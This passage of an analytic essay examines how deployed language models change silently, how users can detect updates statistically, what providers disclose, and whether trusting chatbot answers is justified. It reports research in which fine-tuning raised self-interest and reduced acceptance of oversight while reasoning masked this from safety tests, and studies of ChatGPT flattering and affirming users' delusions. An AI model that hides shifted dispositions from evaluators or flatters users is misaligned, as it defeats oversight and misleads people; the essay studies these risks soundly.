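The share of requests affected varied by time and platform. A third-party summary, also titled *A postmortem of three recent issues*, reports that the routing error affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August. The peak for the same model on Amazon's cloud service was 0.18 percent. About 30 percent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong server. Their later messages were likely to go to the same server, so one person could be affected repeatedly even when the average rate was low.

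Anthropic found the user reports hard to interpret because each fault caused different symptoms, on different platforms and at different rates. A fault that affects only 0.8 percent of requests would also hardly show on a benchmark. It can lower the score by at most 0.8 points, even if it ruins every answer it affects, and the score of a model that normally answers 90 percent of 1,000 questions correctly has a margin of error of about two points. At 16 percent of requests, testers would have had a much better chance of noticing the fault, but only if they had tested at the right time and through the affected servers.

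On 12 September, during the investigation, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, added Opus 3 to the models with corrupted output. Anthropic now tests for unexpected characters before it releases changes, which would catch an out-of-place Thai greeting but not requests sent to the wrong server.

Some users suspected that Anthropic had deliberately served a worse model to save money. Willison (2025) quotes the company's denial that it ever lowers quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. The faults it describes were accidents in a system it was trying to improve, so of these cases they most resemble an instrument going out of adjustment. Anthropic undid or corrected the changes once it found them.

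### Changes around the model

In spring 2026, Claude Code got worse for different reasons. LeadDev lists three changes:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 4 March | Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from "high" to "medium" to make answers faster |
| 26 March | a bug made the tool repeatedly discard the model's earlier reasoning |
| 16 April | a new line in the system prompt limited the model to 25 words between uses of its tools |

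In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic explains that the March change was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so that users could resume them faster. A bug instead cleared it at every later turn, and Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April and removed the word limit on 20 April.

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March. At first, it could not distinguish them from the usual variation in user feedback or reproduce the problems in its own tests and everyday use. Each change had affected different users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a general decline. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic later ran its own code review tool on the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see enough of the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

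Changing a setting can also expose an earlier change in the weights. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. With reasoning switched on, the model answered test questions about self-interest and harmful requests about as well as a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. A provider could therefore release an update that passes every test and see its effects only when someone later lowers the reasoning effort to save time. Kaplan induced the change deliberately in a small model, so the experiment does not show how often this happens with ordinary updates.

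### One name, two months apart

Outsiders can sometimes see that a model has changed but cannot tell which kind of change occurred. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied how ChatGPT responds to people who show signs of delusional or conspiratorial thinking. Another language model played the user in 20-turn conversations, each starting from one of 14 opening messages. Graders marked each reply for good behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help, and for bad behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

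In October 2025, researchers tested a GPT-5 alias that, according to OpenAI, points to the snapshot currently used in ChatGPT. They compared their results with those of SpiralBench, an earlier project that had tested the same alias with the same opening messages in August. The model had shown about ten times as much bad behaviour as good in August, but in October good behaviour was more common by a similarly large factor.

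The August conversations came from a different team, so differences in method might explain some of the change. This is less likely because the results for GPT-4o, also tested on both occasions, stayed about the same. The size of the reversal is less certain than its direction. A GPT-5 snapshot graded both sets for this comparison, whereas human graders gave the October conversations average scores of 5.05 for good behaviour and 1.95 for bad, a ratio of only 2.6 to 1. Each set also had just 14 conversations, and neither was repeated in the same month, so it is unclear how much two runs of one version would differ.

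Kirgis and colleagues go too far when they conclude that such changes make safety testing practically worthless. OpenAI describes the alias as following ChatGPT, and testers who need a fixed version can use a dated snapshot, as Kirgis and colleagues did for their judge. But their point is sound for ChatGPT itself, because its users can learn little from an old test result about the version they have now.

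They also found large differences between ChatGPT and the *API*, the interface through which other programs query a model, even when the model was supposed to be the same. GPT-4o suggested outside help about 40 times as much in ChatGPT as through the API, and its score for bad behaviour was 7.4 in ChatGPT and 12.7 through the API. System prompts, filters, further training or a router could produce such a gap. OpenAI had announced that it might route sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or a reasoning model. If the provider changes any of these in ChatGPT, a test through the API may miss it.

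### New editions and retired ones

When a provider releases a new version under a new name, users know that the system is different but may still assume that it behaves like its predecessor. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) object that developers often quote trustworthiness test scores without saying when they were measured, and reuse them for later versions. They tested three generations each of four open model lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma).

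The conference version of *The Moving Target* describes 180 evaluations with 200 scored answers each, 36,000 in total. With so few questions per evaluation, even two equally good models would get somewhat different scores by chance. If both have a true score of 80 percent and their errors are independent, their measured scores will differ by about 3.2 points on average. The differences between neighbouring generations were well above the paper's estimate of chance differences. That estimate also assumes independent answers, although all the models answered the same questions. Models tend to fail on the same hard questions, which makes chance differences smaller, so the assumption probably makes the test stricter.

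A model's values can also change between versions. According to Kaplan, Naser (2026) traced changes in moral values across released versions of 14 models. Kaplan adds that neither Naser nor Kirgis and colleagues state how small a change their methods could have detected.

When a provider retires a model, users have to accept such differences. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many ChatGPT users complained that it lacked GPT-4o's manner and the rapport they had built up. As Kirgis and colleagues recount, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then announced that GPT-4o would return for paying customers. If a business tested a snapshot that the provider later withdraws, the 119 conversations are evidence about a system the business can no longer use. In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that OpenAI kept its snapshots for only a few months. Users who have downloaded an open model's weights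 can keep running it for as long as they like.

### Does an average improvement protect someone with one task?

Providers usually release an update because it does better on most of their measures. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* quotes OpenAI employees, who wrote in July 2023 that GPT-4 had improved on most metrics but that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse".

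How an update affects users depends on what they use the model for. Between March and June 2023, GPT-4's score rose 37 points on the Wikipedia questions and fell 48 points on counting happy numbers. The effect also depended on how people used the replies. On the same programming problems, someone who copied the code out by hand would have got more working programs after the update, while someone whose software ran the replies directly would have got far fewer.

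Even on a single task, an overall score doesn't show how many errors are new. GPT-4's score on the medical exam fell by 4.2 points, but 12.2 percent of its answers changed. The share of answers that went from right to wrong must exceed the share that went from wrong to right by 4.2 points, and together they cannot exceed 12.2 percent. The old version was therefore right and the new version wrong on between 4.2 and 8.2 percent of all questions.

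New errors can be a problem even when the total falls. Suppose an update to the support chatbot removes serious failures in 1.4 percent of conversations and adds new ones in 1.0 percent, lowering the overall rate from 2.4 to 2.0 percent. With 10,000 conversations a month, 40 fewer customers get bad advice, but 100 get bad advice that the old version would not have given them. The staff may have learned to watch for the old errors and will not expect the new ones.

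A combined score can also stay the same when parts of it change. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven kinds of undesirable behaviour after fine-tuning. The overall score did not change, but the models clearly shifted on self-interest and on accepting human oversight. OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update gave favourable results but had a similar weakness, because it measured whether people liked the answers and not whether the answers were good for them.

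A low error rate on the user's own task protects the user better than a higher average score. If the new version fails seriously in 1 percent of billing disputes, then at most 1 percent of disputes can be ones that only the old version handled correctly. To measure that rate, the company has to know that there is a new version and test it on billing disputes.

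## Can users detect an update, and can providers promise stability?

If a provider updates a model without announcing it, the company with the support chatbot has to infer the change from the chatbot's answers. Detecting it with an ordinary accuracy test takes many questions.

Suppose accuracy falls from 90 to 85 percent, and the company asks each version its own random sample of n questions. The two scores would differ somewhat by chance even without an update. The typical size of this chance difference is the *standard error*:

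standard error = √((0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / n)

At the usual 5 percent level, a tester accepts a difference as real only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A true drop of exactly that size would pass only half the time, because the measured drop is as likely to be too small as too large. For an 80 percent chance of detection (80 percent *power*), the true drop must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Setting 2.8 standard errors equal to 5 percentage points gives

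n = 2.8² × 0.2175 / 0.05² = 682

The company therefore needs about 680 questions for each version. Detecting changes in rare failures takes a larger sample. To notice a rise in serious failures from 1 to 2.5 percent, the company would need about 1,200 conversations with each version, ten times as many as in its acceptance test. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4 percent from one of 0.9 percent takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

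### Asking both versions the same questions

The company can often manage with fewer questions if it gives both versions the same ones. Questions that both versions get right, or both get wrong, then cancel out, and only those on which they differ add noise. If the update breaks a share b of the answers and fixes a share c, the number of questions is

n = 2.8² × (b + c − (b − c)²) / (b − c)²

In each row below, accuracy falls from 90 to 85 percent.

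| Answers the update breaks | Answers the update fixes | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 13.5 % | 8.5 % | about 680 |
| 7 % | 2 % | about 270 |
| 5 % | none | about 150 |

The first row applies if the two versions' errors are unrelated, in which case testing both on the same questions doesn't reduce the number of questions needed. The errors are usually related, because versions of a model tend to fail on the same hard questions. When GPT-4's score on the medical licensing exam fell by 4.2 points in 2023, at most 12.2 percent of its answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. To detect that drop, a tester would need about 1,160 questions per version if each version got different questions, but at most about 530 if both got the same ones.

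The company has to save the old version's answers in advance, since it may be unable to query that version after the update. It also has to allow for repeated testing, because comparing two identical versions every day at the 5 percent significance level would produce about 18 false alarms a year.

### Comparing distributions of answers

Researchers have developed cheaper tests that look for any change in a model's output, without grading the answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare many answers to the same prompts from two sources. The method has four steps:

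1. Choose about 25 prompts and collect around ten answers to each from both sources, with random sampling switched on.
2. Measure the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same character.
3. Calculate the average similarity within each source and between the sources, and combine them: distance = similarity within A + similarity within B − 2 × similarity between A and B.
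4. Find out how large this distance gets by chance, for example by shuffling the answers between the two sources many times and recalculating it.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, "x" and "y". Source A gives "x" 80 percent of the time and "y" 20 percent, while source B gives each half the time. Two answers from A match with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. Two answers from B match with probability 0.5, as does one answer from each source. The distance between the sources is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5, or 0.18. It would be zero if B had the same probabilities as A.

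In simulations, the test had a median power of 77 percent against models altered by *watermarking*, which hides a statistical mark in the text, or *quantization*, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save money. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 *endpoints*, the addresses at which companies serve a model, for four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven of them, or 35 percent, gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper states that the company did not see the results before publication.)

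The Llama audit was possible because anyone can download Meta's weights for comparison. For a closed model, the only reference may be answers saved from the same service at an earlier date. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, by Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), also finds that tests of text alone can miss small changes and can fail to catch a provider that sends only some requests to a different model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used Gao and colleagues' test on services that resell access to well-known models. At one reseller, the answers sold as GPT-5 differed from the official model's on mathematics and science questions. The paper warns that passing the test does not certify a service as faithful, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

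### Watching one token

A model's probabilities for the next token contain more information than the token it outputs. Some services return the logarithms of these probabilities for the five to twenty most likely tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses them to monitor a model with the one-letter prompt "x".

Users can test for an update by requesting one token of output and recording the log probabilities of the candidate tokens. They repeat this several times, because rounding makes the values fluctuate, and average the values for each token. At a later date they do the same and calculate the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. If three tokens averaged −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 before and −0.7, −1.0 and −3.3 afterwards, the difference would be (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3) / 3, or about 0.23. They then repeatedly shuffle the samples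 between the two dates and recalculate the difference to estimate how large it would be by chance.

A one-letter prompt is enough to detect an update because fine-tuning usually changes weights throughout the model, which also affects its response to unrelated text. Chauvin and colleagues tested three detection methods on 290 altered versions of five small models. The score below is the probability that a method gives a higher reading for an altered model than for an unaltered one, so guessing would score 0.5.

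| Method | Score | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Gao and colleagues' test | 0.670 | $146 |

The margins of error of the first two scores overlap, so the one-token method's main advantage over the algebra questions is its lower cost. It could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

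They then monitored 189 endpoints hourly for over four months in 2025. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only if the reading rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights, and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. The method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware, and one of the 37 was probably a superficial change in how the service labelled its tokens. Many users cannot apply the method, because only 23 percent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, returned log probabilities.

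### A test with known doses

Neither method shows whether a model has become worse. Kaplan's test, published in October 2026, measures changes in specific kinds of behaviour and has a stated limit on how small a change it can detect. One part measures self-interest, defined as seeking more resources or access than a task requires. This part has 30 questions, each in six wordings, and another language model judges the answers.

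Kaplan first ran a *null test*, in which every version answered every question twice. The true difference between two runs of one version is zero, so any measured difference is noise. The two runs typically differed by about 3 percentage points on self-interest. The 95 percent interval excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons, as expected by chance. Scoring the same answers again showed that the judge contributed little of the noise, so adding questions would improve the test more than a better judge would.

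Kaplan then created changes of known strength by varying what share of the 6,000 medical answers in the fine-tuning data was harmful. The table shows how far Qwen3.5-9B's share of acceptable answers on self-interest fell below that of a copy trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of the training answers | Fall with reasoning on | Fall with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25 % | 0.0 points | 4.7 points |
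| 50 % | 0.9 points | 15.0 points |
| 75 % | 1.2 points | 30.4 points |
| 90 % | 8.7 points | 36.1 points |
| 100 % | 12.1 points | 42.9 points |

With reasoning on, the test could detect only falls of about 3 points or more, so the model trained on 75 percent harmful answers would have passed. In a further experiment with the same percentage of harmful answers, about 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the change. A company that tests a model with reasoning on should therefore test it again before lowering the reasoning effort.

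The experiments covered only two small open models, and only Qwen could reason, so it is unknown whether reasoning hides as much in larger models. Readings for the same weights also varied by up to about 3 points between servers, and users of a hosted model can't choose the server.

### Does the change matter?

A very sensitive test will flag changes that no customer would notice, such as a single step of fine-tuning. When Gao and colleagues compared their distance with the difference in accuracy on programming problems, the distance accounted for only about 39 percent of the variation. Some pairs of endpoints were far apart although both solved almost nothing, because one wrote faulty code and the other wrote nonsense. Conversely, an update that makes the chatbot misstate one late fee might hardly affect its continuations of Wikipedia articles, but it would mislead every customer who asks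 about that fee.

*RADE* (2026) suggests counting how often two versions choose a different kind of response to the same request, such as answering, declining or passing the case to staff. If two versions of the chatbot differ in this way on 40 of 1,000 saved messages, staff can read those 40 and decide whether the new responses are better. This count misses cases where both versions answer but only one is right, so the paper recommends grading correctness as well.

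The company can combine the methods. If its provider returns log probabilities, it can check one token every hour for a few cents a year, then run the more expensive test on saved billing disputes when the check raises an alarm. It should also run that test at regular intervals, because a change to a filter or a retrieved document may leave the response to "x" unchanged.

### What providers disclose and promise

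Users would need fewer of these tests if providers documented what they serve. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), examined the public documentation of seven developers and six hosting companies. It looked for a precise name for the version that was evaluated for safety, a matching name in the service's responses, and a rule for when changes require a new evaluation. None of the 13 providers had all three. Users therefore cannot confirm from public documents that a published safety result applies to the system they are using.

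Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, reached a similar conclusion about nine developers that sell access to their models.

| What the developer provides | Developers |
|---|---|
| Dated or numbered versions | 9 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| A list of the snapshots that aliases point to | 2 of 9 |
| The exact snapshot used in the safety evaluation | 1 of 9 (Anthropic, in part) |
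| A way for outsiders to match a response to an evaluation | 0 of 9 |

OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" but does not identify the dated snapshot. Six of the nine developers also have terms of service that restrict or could discourage benchmarking. One author scored all the developers and the other checked the evidence, so some individual scores are open to dispute.

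Providers are fairly open about changing which model an alias points to. Abraham and Bucknall quote Anthropic's documents as saying that its aliases "update over time", and Google's as saying that its auto-updated alias "always points to the latest stable model". DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in 19 months. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) therefore advises programmers to request a fixed version and record its name with every run. According to Anthropic's documentation, its model names since Claude 4.6 refer to fixed snapshots.

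A model name that looks fixed may not guarantee fixed behaviour. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) reports that Google released gemini-3.7-flash on 13 August 2026 and began sending requests for it to gemini-3.8-flash on 8 October. Facchini also had a dated GPT-4.1 snapshot choose how much to invest in start-ups in September 2025 and again a year later, using identical prompts. The model gave more money to founders from elite universities both times, but their advantage was only about four fifths as large the second time.

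The cause of that change is unclear. In 2025, Facchini did not save the model name that the service returned, so the first version can be identified only from the program that sent the requests. The result does not contradict Chauvin and colleagues, who found no changes at OpenAI but stopped monitoring well before the second test. If the weights stayed the same, a change in how OpenAI served them could explain the difference.

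Promises about retirement are weaker still. Facchini found notice periods of zero to six months in the documents of six firms, which the firms can edit. In both cases Facchini could check, the provider gave less notice than it had promised. New York City requires bias audits of AI hiring tools and accepts a result for up to a year, longer than any of these notice periods. Retirement dates also depend on the seller. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service listed it until 10 September.

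Better promises are technically possible. Replicate, a hosting company, labels each version with a *content hash*, a short code computed from its files. Any change to the files produces a different code, and customers can still use an old version's code to request it. Users have to trust that the host runs the files it names. Cai and colleagues discuss special hardware that could prove this, but providers would have to adopt it.

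Scientists may be unable to reproduce a result from a hosted model a year later. *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies* proposes that papers using such models include a small set of test prompts, a record of the version and settings, and a program that repeats the test. The prompts might check that the model still follows a data format or still refuses a certain request. These checks take little effort and would explain some failed replications, but a few dozen prompts would usually miss a five-point fall in accuracy.

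### Running the weights yourself

A user can avoid most of these problems by downloading an open model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) points out that a known set of weights is fixed by definition. The user also controls the system prompt, filters and settings, and decides when to switch to a new version.

Hardware, software and quantization can still change the answers even when the weights stay the same. Michaelov and colleagues recommend recording these details along with the date and source of the download. They also advise keeping a copy of the files, since the publisher may replace or remove them.

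Open weights provide much less protection when another company runs the model. Nearly all the changes that Chauvin and colleagues suspected were in open models on hosted services, and one in three of the Llama endpoints that Gao and colleagues tested differed from the published weights. Many users have no alternative, because the largest open models require expensive hardware. Those who can run a model themselves also have to maintain it. If they never update it, its errors remain and its knowledge becomes outdated.

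### Permission to change within limits

A promise never to change would also prevent improvements. American medical device law has a compromise, the *predetermined change control plan*. A maker normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to review a plan for future changes together with the device. The maker can then make those changes without another submission, as long as it follows the plan. The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI asks for three parts, which the company could adapt for its chatbot:

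| Part of the plan | What it states | Possible content for the support chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | which changes the maker intends to make | a move to a newer snapshot, or edits to the system prompt, but no new kinds of dispute |
| Modification protocol | how the maker will develop, test and release each change, and what results it must achieve | saved disputes for both versions, then 119 new conversations without a serious failure |
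| Impact assessment | the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the maker will limit the risks | a check for new errors in each language, and a way to restore the old version |

The protocol has to allow for the number of updates. If six successive versions each have a true serious failure rate of 2.5 percent, the chance that at least one will pass the 119-conversation test is about 26 percent. A company that expects frequent updates should therefore use a stricter test for each one.

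The company can write such a plan for changes that it makes itself. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) similarly proposes that companies treat model updates as controlled software changes and test them before adopting them. But this works only if the old version stays available during the test. Six months would normally be long enough, but if the provider gives no notice, the company has no old version to return to. The plan also can't prevent the provider from changing a filter or a default setting without telling anyone. It can only require regular monitoring and set out what happens after an alarm, such as sending disputes to staff until the chatbot passes its tests again. That might not be enough for a medical device, whose maker would find a plan much easier to write and follow if it ran open weights on its own servers.

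A provider could also write a plan for the hosted model itself, which could include rules that Abraham and Bucknall propose. A large change in capabilities or refusals would require a full new evaluation, and a measurable shift in answers to a large set of prompts would require updated documentation. The provider would also have to log any change to the system prompt, filters, routing or tools within a fixed period. Abraham and Bucknall give numerical thresholds only as illustrations, and warn that providers might tune their models to the test prompts while behaviour changes elsewhere.

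The provider would struggle most with the required results, because an FDA plan applies to a device with a stated intended use and a general model has none. The provider could still commit to limits on a published list of tasks, such as explaining bills in English, and keep the old snapshot available whenever a new one does not meet them. Customers with other tasks would have to test each update themselves, but they would at least know when to.

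## Is belief in a model's answer justified when its reliability varies?

Even if a provider publishes limits for its model, many users will never read them and must still decide whether to believe its answers. Suppose a mother in Porto asks a chatbot in Portuguese how much paracetamol to give a child who weighs 12 kilograms. The chatbot answers 180 milligrams, a standard single dose, and she believes it. Her belief is true, but a lucky guess can also be true, so philosophers also ask whether a belief is *justified*, which means roughly that it has the right kind of support.

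According to *process reliabilism*, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Alvin Goldman gave the theory its best-known form in 1979. A process is usually considered reliable if it produces a high ratio of true to false beliefs in some relevant set of situations (Beddor 2026, *Reliabilism and its Rivals*). Ordinary vision and memory are reliable by this standard, unlike guesswork and wishful thinking. The required ratio is vague, but the process doesn't have to be perfect, so a justified belief can be false.

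### One answer, four descriptions

The theory requires a success rate for the process behind the mother's belief, but that process has many correct descriptions. The rates below are invented.

| Description of the process | True beliefs |
|---|---|
| Believing what a chatbot says | 90 % |
| Believing what this version says about medicine | 96 % |
| Believing what this version says about drug doses in Portuguese | 88 % |
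| Believing what this version says in Portuguese about paracetamol for a child of known weight | 99 % |

The mother was both "believing this version about medicine" and "believing this version about drug doses in Portuguese". If justification requires 95 percent reliability, she is justified when the process is described the first way and unjustified when it is described the second way.

Conee and Feldman (1998) made this difficulty famous in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*. In their example, a woman looks out of a window and sees a maple tree. The process behind her belief can be described as using her eyes, which is fairly reliable, or as recognising a maple by its look, which is more reliable. It can also be described as classifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is generally unreliable, though here the obstruction is glass. They require a rule that selects the relevant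 description in every case, fits sensible judgements about justification, and doesn't bring in another theory of justification under a new name. Picking a convenient description for each case is like explaining every horse race by saying that "the suitable type" of horse won. They call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak".

Some later philosophers have looked for the rule in ordinary speech. Beddor describes an experiment in which people watched clips from the television series *CSI* and said how a character had reached a conclusion. For 12 of the 16 clips, more than half of the participants used the same verb. If asked how the mother reached her belief, most people would presumably say that a chatbot told her. That is the broadest description in the table, and with a reliability of 90 percent, her belief would be unjustified.

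### Measuring over a smaller range

Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, accepts a broad description of how a belief is formed but measures reliability over fewer cases. He imagines someone who cannot see a picture and believes a program's statement about what it shows. The best programs are right about more than 90 percent of test pictures, but they are unreliable over all possible pictures, because most arrangements of pixels are nonsense and the programs usually label them anyway. Programs can also mislabel realistic pictures. In one experiment, a program misidentified vehicles in 97 percent of possible poses and mistook an overturned school bus for a snowplough. Buijsman concludes that failures on remote inputs should not count, since people can surely get some justified beliefs from such programs.

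The nonsense pictures are weak support for this conclusion, because hardly anyone shows them to a program. Conee and Feldman's definition of reliability already excludes them, since it covers only situations "of the sort we typically encounter". Buijsman gives a better example, programs that classify faces by gender. One was about 99 percent accurate for white men and 65.3 percent accurate for the group it served worst. Both groups' faces are typical inputs, and the program was meant for everyone. A single accuracy rate would not show that it is dependable for one group and poor for another.

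Buijsman limits the range in two ways:

- **Content.** The range covers cases in which the program gives a similar answer, and cases in which it should have. If it recognises 60 of 100 hammers and never calls anything else a hammer, the 40 misses count too.
- **Input.** The range covers only inputs that are sufficiently similar to the actual one and could plausibly occur. For a white man's face, these are mostly other white men's faces, but not faces with a third eye.

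It is debatable whether the misses should count, because a user will always be right to believe this program when it outputs "hammer", however many hammers it misses.

### Why not describe the process more narrowly?

Someone could keep the usual way of measuring reliability and treat "believing this chatbot about paracetamol" as a separate process. Buijsman objects that most accounts classify processes by what happens in the believer's mind. On one account, the type of process depends on the believer's evidence, which here is always that the program said so. On another, it depends on the mental steps and on factors that alter them, such as attention. A user who believes whatever appears on the screen takes the same steps whether or not the program is reliable on that input.

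A third account divides a process by every factor that affects its success rate. Buijsman rejects this with an example from the philosopher Jack Lyons, in which someone "multiplies" two positive whole numbers by adding them. The method works only for 2 × 2, so dividing by success rate gives one process for 2 × 2, which is always right, and another for everything else, which is always wrong. Beliefs would then be justified exactly when they are true. Dividing a language model's answers by exact prompt can lead to the same problem. At temperature zero, with the rounding also fixed, an exact prompt always produces the same answer, so its success rate on a question with a fixed correct answer is either 0 or 100 percent.

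Buijsman's objection is less convincing for chatbots than for picture programs, because he assumes that the program takes the same steps for every input. A chatbot may send one question to a different model and search the web to answer another. If users can see that an answer came from a search, believing it may count as a separate process even on the accounts he discusses. But they can't see the server load or an unannounced update, and his objection still applies to those.

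### Athena and Fortuna

David Henderson and Terence Horgan take the opposite view from Buijsman. They hold that a process must be reliable across a very wide range of possible circumstances, including ones that never occur. They conclude this from an example, which Buijsman recounts, of a district full of fake barns where only the yellow barns are real. Athena has long experience of barns, but the fakes there often fool her. Fortuna saw her first barn yesterday. It was yellow, and she now takes every yellow building for a barn. Fortuna is always right in this district, yet only Athena's beliefs seem justified.

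GPT-4 resembled Fortuna in 2023, when it called nearly every number prime and did well on a test that contained only primes. Buijsman, following Peter Graham, replies that the reliability must not be accidental. A bird that recognises its mate by beak colour will fail in many artificial settings, but its success in the wild is not accidental. Similarly, a program's success with white men's faces is not accidental if it was trained mainly on them. Buijsman's own range also gives the right result for GPT-4, that it was unreliable, because many numbers similar to a prime are not prime.

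He leaves a full account of accidental reliability to later work. He also accepts that Athena would lose her justification if the district of fake barns were large and varied enough to fill her whole range, although nobody could blame her for trusting her eyes.

### When are two questions similar?

Buijsman suggests measuring similarity with a distance such as

distance = Σ_k |x_k − y_k| / m_k

where x_k and y_k are the values of variable k in the two inputs and m_k is its typical deviation from the median. Suppose two loan applicants are 40 and 45 years old and earn €30,000 and €36,000, and the typical deviations are 10 years and €12,000. The distance is 5/10 + 6,000/12,000, or 1.

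A sentence has no such list of variables. Counting changed characters is a poor measure of similarity, because "12 kg" and "120 kg" differ by one character but require different doses, while two faithful paraphrases may share hardly any words. If similarity depends on meaning, paraphrases are the most similar sentences, yet a model may answer one correctly and another wrongly.

A range can still be defined, because the wrong answers only lower the success rate over it. If the chatbot gives the right dose for nine out of ten equally common paraphrases, its reliability over those paraphrases is 90 percent, even if the mother's own wording always gets the right dose.

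It is harder to decide how far the range should extend. These rates are also invented:

| Range around the mother's question | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Her exact wording, sent repeatedly | 100 % |
| Careful paraphrases in Portuguese | 97 % |
| The above and hurried messages with spelling mistakes | 93 % |
| The above and the same question in other languages | 89 % |

With a threshold of 95 percent, whether her belief is justified depends on whether the range includes prompts with other people's spelling mistakes. This is the generality problem again, now about how wide the range should be. Buijsman wants ranges that are "reasonably large, but not too large", which is not yet the principled rule that Conee and Feldman demand. He also cannot set the boundary where the model starts to fail, because he insists on choosing the range independently of the success rate.

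A tester could replace the distance with frequencies, as in Zhao's specification, and weight each wording by how often parents with this question use it. This gives a definite figure, but that figure is an average and may not fit how the mother writes. A company that has to publish a failure rate could sensibly use this convention, though nothing in reliabilism shows that the mother's justification depends on the figure it produces.

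### An instrument, an expert or neither?

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, Agents, and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that deep learning, the technology behind language models, has features of both scientific instruments and scientific experts. People rely on an instrument such as a thermometer for different reasons than they rely on an expert such as a doctor, and Duede argues that the grounds for believing deep learning is reliable can't be reduced to either kind. Duede doesn't dispute that scientists can be justified in relying on it, and asks what could justify them.

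Language models differ from instruments in how they arrive at their output. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, explains that a classical instrument applies a fixed, physics-based rule that its maker specifies in advance. A learned system gets its rule from training data and design choices, and two systems trained to measure the same quantity can differ systematically. Roche's engineers know that an enzyme reacts with glucose, which helps them work out what might interfere. Developers of language models have no comparable theory for predicting that a spelling mistake will matter and a line break won't.

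The methods people use to judge other people work poorly too. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, examines five ways of deciding whether to believe a claim:

| Method | Why it can work with ordinary sources | Problem with a chatbot, according to Magnus |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | the source has an established standing | it has a model of how people write, not of the world |
| Style | people who write like experts often know the subject | it learns expert style without the knowledge |
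| Plausibility | a sincere and plausible claim may be worth believing | it does not separate guesses from assertions |
| Calibration | a source that is right about what the reader knows is probably right about the rest | success on one topic says little about the next |
| Sampling | several sources agree | more answers from chatbots add little, and other sources make the chatbot unnecessary |

Calibration is the method closest to a laboratory's checks. It works with ordinary sources because it would be a coincidence if their knowledge ended exactly where the reader's does. Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a label that appears in only a handful of papers. The chatbot could explain a related and much-discussed argument well and then get the thesis wrong. In one exchange, it credited the thesis to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, although only James appears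 in its name.

These examples come from a 2023 version of ChatGPT. Current chatbots can often search the web and link to what they find, so a reader can check an authority. Sampling is also more useful than Magnus allows, since contradictory replies reveal an error. His point about calibration has held up better, as the survey by Vafa and colleagues shows. The demand scales help testers who have thousands of results but don't help a parent with one question.

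### Scores, good practice and rare disasters

If outsiders cannot follow how a program reaches its answers, they may look for other signs that it is reliable. In *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, Durán calls this view *computational reliabilism* and groups the signs into three kinds: the program's technical performance, the scientific practice behind it, and its acceptance by relevant communities after debate and testing.

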